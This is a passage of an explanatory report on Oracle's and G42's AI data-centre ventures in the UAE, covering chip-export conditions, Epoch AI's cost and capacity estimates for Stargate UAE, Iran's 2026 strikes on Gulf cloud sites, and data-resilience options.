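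Outsiders can't judge whether all this is enough, because the Commerce Department has not published the conditions it attached to the November approval. The Middle East Institute, which broadly favours the deal, has urged it to publish them. Just Security argues that the limits on Chinese remote access were conditions of the export licences, so they lapsed when the July 2026 rule removed the licence requirement for approved companies. The Commerce Department's restrictions on prohibited users and uses still apply to those companies. These should help prevent diversion, but it is less clear that they cover customers who only rent computing time.

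*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected to the July rule partly because of Sheikh Tahnoon's reported purchase of 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. When Democrats raised the purchase in February, Helberg denied that it had bought access to chips, saying that the United States wanted to export them anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had severed its ties with China. TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct.

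### Computing power and cost

Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimates of the cluster's size, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the expected availability of chips. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. The megawatt figures cover the computing equipment but not cooling. The middle column below is the difference between Epoch AI's two projections.

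| | First 200 MW | Remaining 800 MW | Full gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 1,768,000 | 2,021,000 |
| Capital cost | $7.6 billion | $30.3 billion | $37.9 billion |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 1,265 | 2,210 | 2,021 |
| Cost per MW | $38.0 million | $37.9 million | $37.9 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $30,000 | about $17,100 | about $18,800 |

The figure for the first phase agrees well with the other public figures. If the phase holds 100,000 chips, as Reuters expected, each would have the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, which is reasonable for the Blackwell chips in a GB300 system.

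Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt would have five times the power of the first phase but eight times the computing capacity. It doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that it expects newer chips in the later buildings. Those chips would have to do about 75 per cent more work per megawatt than the first ones. Cost per megawatt hardly changes, so each unit of computing power becomes much cheaper. If the later buildings used GB300s as well, the full gigawatt would provide only about 1,265,000 H100-equivalents.

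Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion is about a quarter more than the $30 billion given for the one-gigawatt cluster in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The two may not conflict, since the UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said in January 2026 that the project would cost "over $30 billion". It isn't certain what his figure covered, though, because Capacity's *UAE’s Stargate AI data centre project to cost over $30bn* (2026) attached it to a five-gigawatt project. Spread over five gigawatts, $30 billion is only $6 million per megawatt, less than a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate. That might pay for buildings and power equipment but not for the chips, so the figure makes more sense for one gigawatt.

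## The 2026 attacks and the state of Oracle's UAE projects

The month after Al Olama gave that figure, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and by 1 March it was hitting data centres too.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. In Bahrain, a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site the same morning. These were the first attacks with physical weapons on public cloud infrastructure, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the London defence think tank RUSI. AWS said the attacks had caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, Fortune reported in *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

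AWS has one region in the UAE, with three availability zones, its equivalent of Oracle's availability domains. The strikes disabled two of the three at once, which defeated the usual precaution of keeping copies in more than one zone (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the disruption affected banking systems, payment services and ride-hailing platforms.

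At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS's services in the region were still disrupted in September, Reuters reported in The Straits Times.

Bahrain came under attack again in July, and Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said its missiles had hit two Amazon data centres there. Bloomberg checked the claim against European Space Agency images and found damage at both, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*.

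### The claimed strike on Oracle in Dubai

In early March, after the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the IRGC considered "legitimate targets", including the offices and infrastructure of Oracle and other American technology companies. On 31 March the IRGC threatened 18 companies by name, accusing them of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The 18 included Oracle, Microsoft, Nvidia and Cisco. They also included G42, which is Emirati, although news reports described all 18 as American.

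Oracle shares a $9 billion American military cloud contract with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the Amazon sites it hit in March were running any military work, and there is no sign that Iran knew more about Oracle's Dubai region.

On 2 April the IRGC said it had struck an Oracle data centre in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain. The Dubai government's media office denied the Oracle claim that evening and called it "fake news", according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 4 April the same office confirmed that debris from an aerial interception had fallen on the facade of "the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City", a business park for technology companies. It called the incident minor and said nobody was hurt, The Tribune's *UAE* reported.

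The second statement does not confirm the IRGC's claim. Lokmat Times' *Iran Attack* dates the damage to the early hours of 4 April, after the IRGC had announced its strike, so the two probably concern separate events. The building also probably doesn't house the cloud region's machines, whose location is unconfirmed. Dubai Media Office's *Oracle expands presence in Dubai* describes a customer experience centre that Oracle has in Dubai Internet City.

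Dubai has a reputation for safety to protect, and the IRGC wants its attacks to look effective, so neither is a neutral source. July images from Bahrain showed that not all of the IRGC's claims are false. The best independent evidence on the Oracle claim is the lack of any known report of an Oracle outage in Dubai at the time. The Dubai region has only one availability domain, so a serious hit would probably have caused failures that customers noticed quickly, as Amazon's customers did in March. A small interruption could have gone unreported, and Oracle made no immediate comment. The IRGC probably did not hit the data centre, or did it little harm.

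### What a second copy in the same country is worth

After the March strikes, whether customers could recover their data depended on where they had stored it. AWS told customers that it cannot restore data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, according to a notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. A firm with another copy in one of the other two zones may still recover it, but may have to wait for AWS to finish repairs. A firm with a backup in Frankfurt could restore it there and resume operations. AWS said most customers had recovered in other regions, from backups or from data they could still copy out.

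Bahrain was a poor backup location. In May, the database company MongoDB's service notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) warned that data held only in Amazon's Bahrain region could not be recovered. In March, the software company Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) had advised customers to restore their systems in other AWS regions, "ideally in Europe".

Oracle's customers in the UAE can use a second region in the same country, which Amazon's could not. But the second region offers limited protection against deliberate attacks. Iran hit sites in two countries on the same morning, and Dubai and Abu Dhabi are much closer to each other than either is to Bahrain.

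RUSI concludes that the strikes weaken the case for basing cloud sovereignty on keeping data in the country. It points to Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services while Russia was bombing it. RUSI also argues that if American cloud providers like Oracle are targets, a government that relies on them for resilience takes on some of their risk. Local ownership may not remove that risk, since G42 was on the IRGC's list. A cloud such as du's National Hypercloud, which an Emirati company runs on Oracle technology, might attract less attention, but its machines are still in the UAE.

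One compromise is to keep the live system in the UAE and an encrypted backup abroad, with only the customer holding the keys. The customer has to keep a copy of the keys somewhere that would survive an attack, because the backup is useless without them. Regulators would also have to accept that storing encrypted data abroad satisfies data residency rules.

### Oracle's response

Nagraj (2026), in *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, reported on 29 October that Oracle was still adding sites in both countries as demand for AI grew. The company was wary of making their locations public because Iran had targeted several data centres in the Gulf. It was also offering customers "digital embassies". The number of new sites is unconfirmed, as is whether they will expand the existing regions or form new ones.

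A digital embassy, or data embassy, usually stores a country's data in a data centre abroad under an agreement that keeps the data subject to the home country's law. Estonia, which RUSI cites as an example, keeps backups of important state records in Luxembourg this way. With a similar agreement, an Emirati ministry could keep a copy of its data in Europe without simply handing it over to European jurisdiction.

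Oracle could supply the machines for this, but the legal protection would have to come from an agreement between governments. That agreement would not bind American courts either, so the CLOUD Act would still matter if Oracle held the keys. The term can also describe the reverse, where a Gulf country hosts another state's data, and it is unclear which one Oracle means. Emirati customers worried about another attack would benefit more from copies abroad.

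Withholding data centre locations from the public offers limited protection. Satellites can photograph the substantial power and cooling equipment that a large data centre needs, and Iran has already published a map of one site that its owners had not publicized. Secrecy might still help with smaller sites inside ordinary industrial buildings. Customers, however, need to know how far apart the two copies of their data are. The UAE's cloud security policy also requires them to know where their data is, so Oracle would presumably have to tell them the locations privately.

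### The threat to Stargate UAE and the revised campus plan

In a video from early April, the Iranian military spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari said that if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, Iran would respond with the "complete and utter annihilation" of energy and technology infrastructure belonging to Israel and to companies in the region with American shareholders. The video then showed satellite pictures of the Stargate UAE construction site. Tarre notes that the IRGC's earlier threats against companies had not singled out a particular facility. He found no confirmed attack on the site as of 7 April.

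Tarre also writes that Oracle "oversees cloud infrastructure" at Stargate UAE, which fits the likely division of work with OpenAI, but he gives no source. An attack would cost Oracle most if it owned some of the chips. If G42 owns them all, Oracle's direct exposure is mainly its staff and contract.

Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, on the outskirts of Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops and Iran targeted it during the war, so the cluster would be at some risk even if Iran did not target the cluster itself.

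Emirati officials began reviewing their plans for AI infrastructure soon after Iran's attacks started. On 11 September Reuters, citing six people familiar with the matter, reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the whole five-gigawatt campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of one ten-square-mile site. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and building those for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but there are mountains in the northern and north-eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah.

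The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam them. It will likely add blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. The first phase is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack, so most of these changes apply to later construction.

G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that its details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. Reuters' sources also expected the first phase to go ahead, so the two accounts are compatible. OpenAI said it was making good progress. Oracle did not respond. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

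Some protection is fairly cheap. *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, cites an estimate from Integrated Security Systems that perimeter walls and shielding for servers add about 5 to 7 per cent to the cost of a data centre. The firm sells blast-proof panels, so it has an interest in making them look affordable. On Epoch AI's figure of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts, that is $380 million to $530 million, or less if the percentage covers only the building and not the chips. Underground halls and missile interceptors would cost extra.

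Dispersal could also make the campus less suitable for training the largest AI models. Training works best when thousands of chips share one very fast network, and links between distant sites are slower. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites because each request needs only a few chips, so a scattered campus could still serve Emirati agencies and companies well. More sites would mean more places for the UAE to defend and for the United States to check for missing chips.

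### How far the first 200 megawatts have got

There was no known report by early December 2026 that Stargate UAE had opened. Its backers had promised to open it before the end of the year. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase should be operational by then. Around the start of September, Khazna, G42's data centre developer, told Bloomberg that it was on track to deliver the 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter. According to Fattah and colleagues, work had continued through the war, with extra measures to protect the builders at the war's peak.

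The outside evidence is older than those promises. On 18 November 2026, Epoch AI listed the cluster as under construction with no computing capacity running, and projected that its first two buildings would be operational in December. But its latest satellite image, which shows both buildings only partly built, is from 16 November 2025. That was more than three months before the war, so the image can't show whether the fighting slowed the work.

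Epoch AI estimated the December date partly by comparing the Abu Dhabi site with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman project was more than a year late and is now also due in December. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind Ajman's but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects the two projects to finish together. This is a reasonable way to estimate a date from few images, but it depends on the Ajman project meeting its deadline after missing earlier ones.

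"Delivered" may also mean less than "operational". Khazna can hand over a finished building with power and cooling before all the servers are installed and tested. The first chips under the US–UAE agreement arrived only in May 2026, and the number now at the site is unconfirmed. A partial opening in December, with more servers following in 2027, would fit Khazna's statement.

The full gigawatt is much less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028. In its most optimistic schedule, eight more 100-megawatt buildings all start in December 2025 and take a year and a half to build, but Epoch saw no clear sign of them in the last image. If they all started in January 2027, they would be finished in mid-2028 at the same pace. Finding new sites or digging underground would probably take longer.

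Fattah and colleagues report that OpenAI has retreated from other international Stargate sites, and that the UAE campus is said to have dropped the Stargate name for its first phase. These reports are weak evidence that OpenAI is leaving the UAE, because the company still says it is working on the infrastructure there.

### Oracle among the Gulf's cloud and AI providers

The war has not ended the Gulf's AI plans. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, calls it misguided to conclude otherwise and argues that Iran failed to achieve its aim. Later announcements support his view so far. In September Microsoft said it would invest more than $10 billion in the region, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). An adviser to data centre operators told Bloomberg that foreign investors were divided, with some carrying on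 almost as before and others waiting.

Oracle is well placed by number of public cloud regions. It has two in the UAE, as does Microsoft, while Amazon has one, which was badly damaged. Oracle also has two in Saudi Arabia, where it likewise promotes using one region as backup for the other. It announced plans for a third there in 2023, according to w.media's *Oracle announces second OCI region in Oman*. Microsoft's first Saudi region was due to open to customers in November 2026 with three availability zones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026). The number of regions is a poor measure of size, since one region can hold far more servers than another. G42 is harder to compare because its company Core42 hosts Oracle's and Microsoft's technology and also sells its own services.

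For AI capacity, the better measure is megawatts, and most of the large numbers are plans.

| Project | Planned AI capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | More than 6,000 MW | Humain says it is on track |
| G42's UAE–US AI Campus | 5,000 MW | First 200 MW due in late 2026 |
| Amazon, Saudi Arabia | Up to 50 MW | By 2028 |
| Oracle's Abu Dhabi Supercluster | Roughly 8 to 11 MW | Announced in November 2025 |

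Fattah and colleagues give the figures for Humain and Amazon. The Amazon figure covers only the company's part of Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone". Oracle gave the size of its Supercluster in chips, so the last row is converted to megawatts using the Middle East Institute's and Just Security's estimates of chips per megawatt. The table omits Microsoft's $10 billion because it is a sum of money and covers ordinary cloud services as well as AI.

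On these figures, Oracle's own announced AI cluster in the UAE has about a twentieth of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE's first phase. Oracle's importance in Gulf AI therefore depends mostly on Stargate UAE, which G42 is building, and on how much of that site Oracle will run. Winston Ma, a New York University professor and AI investor, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's largest projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".
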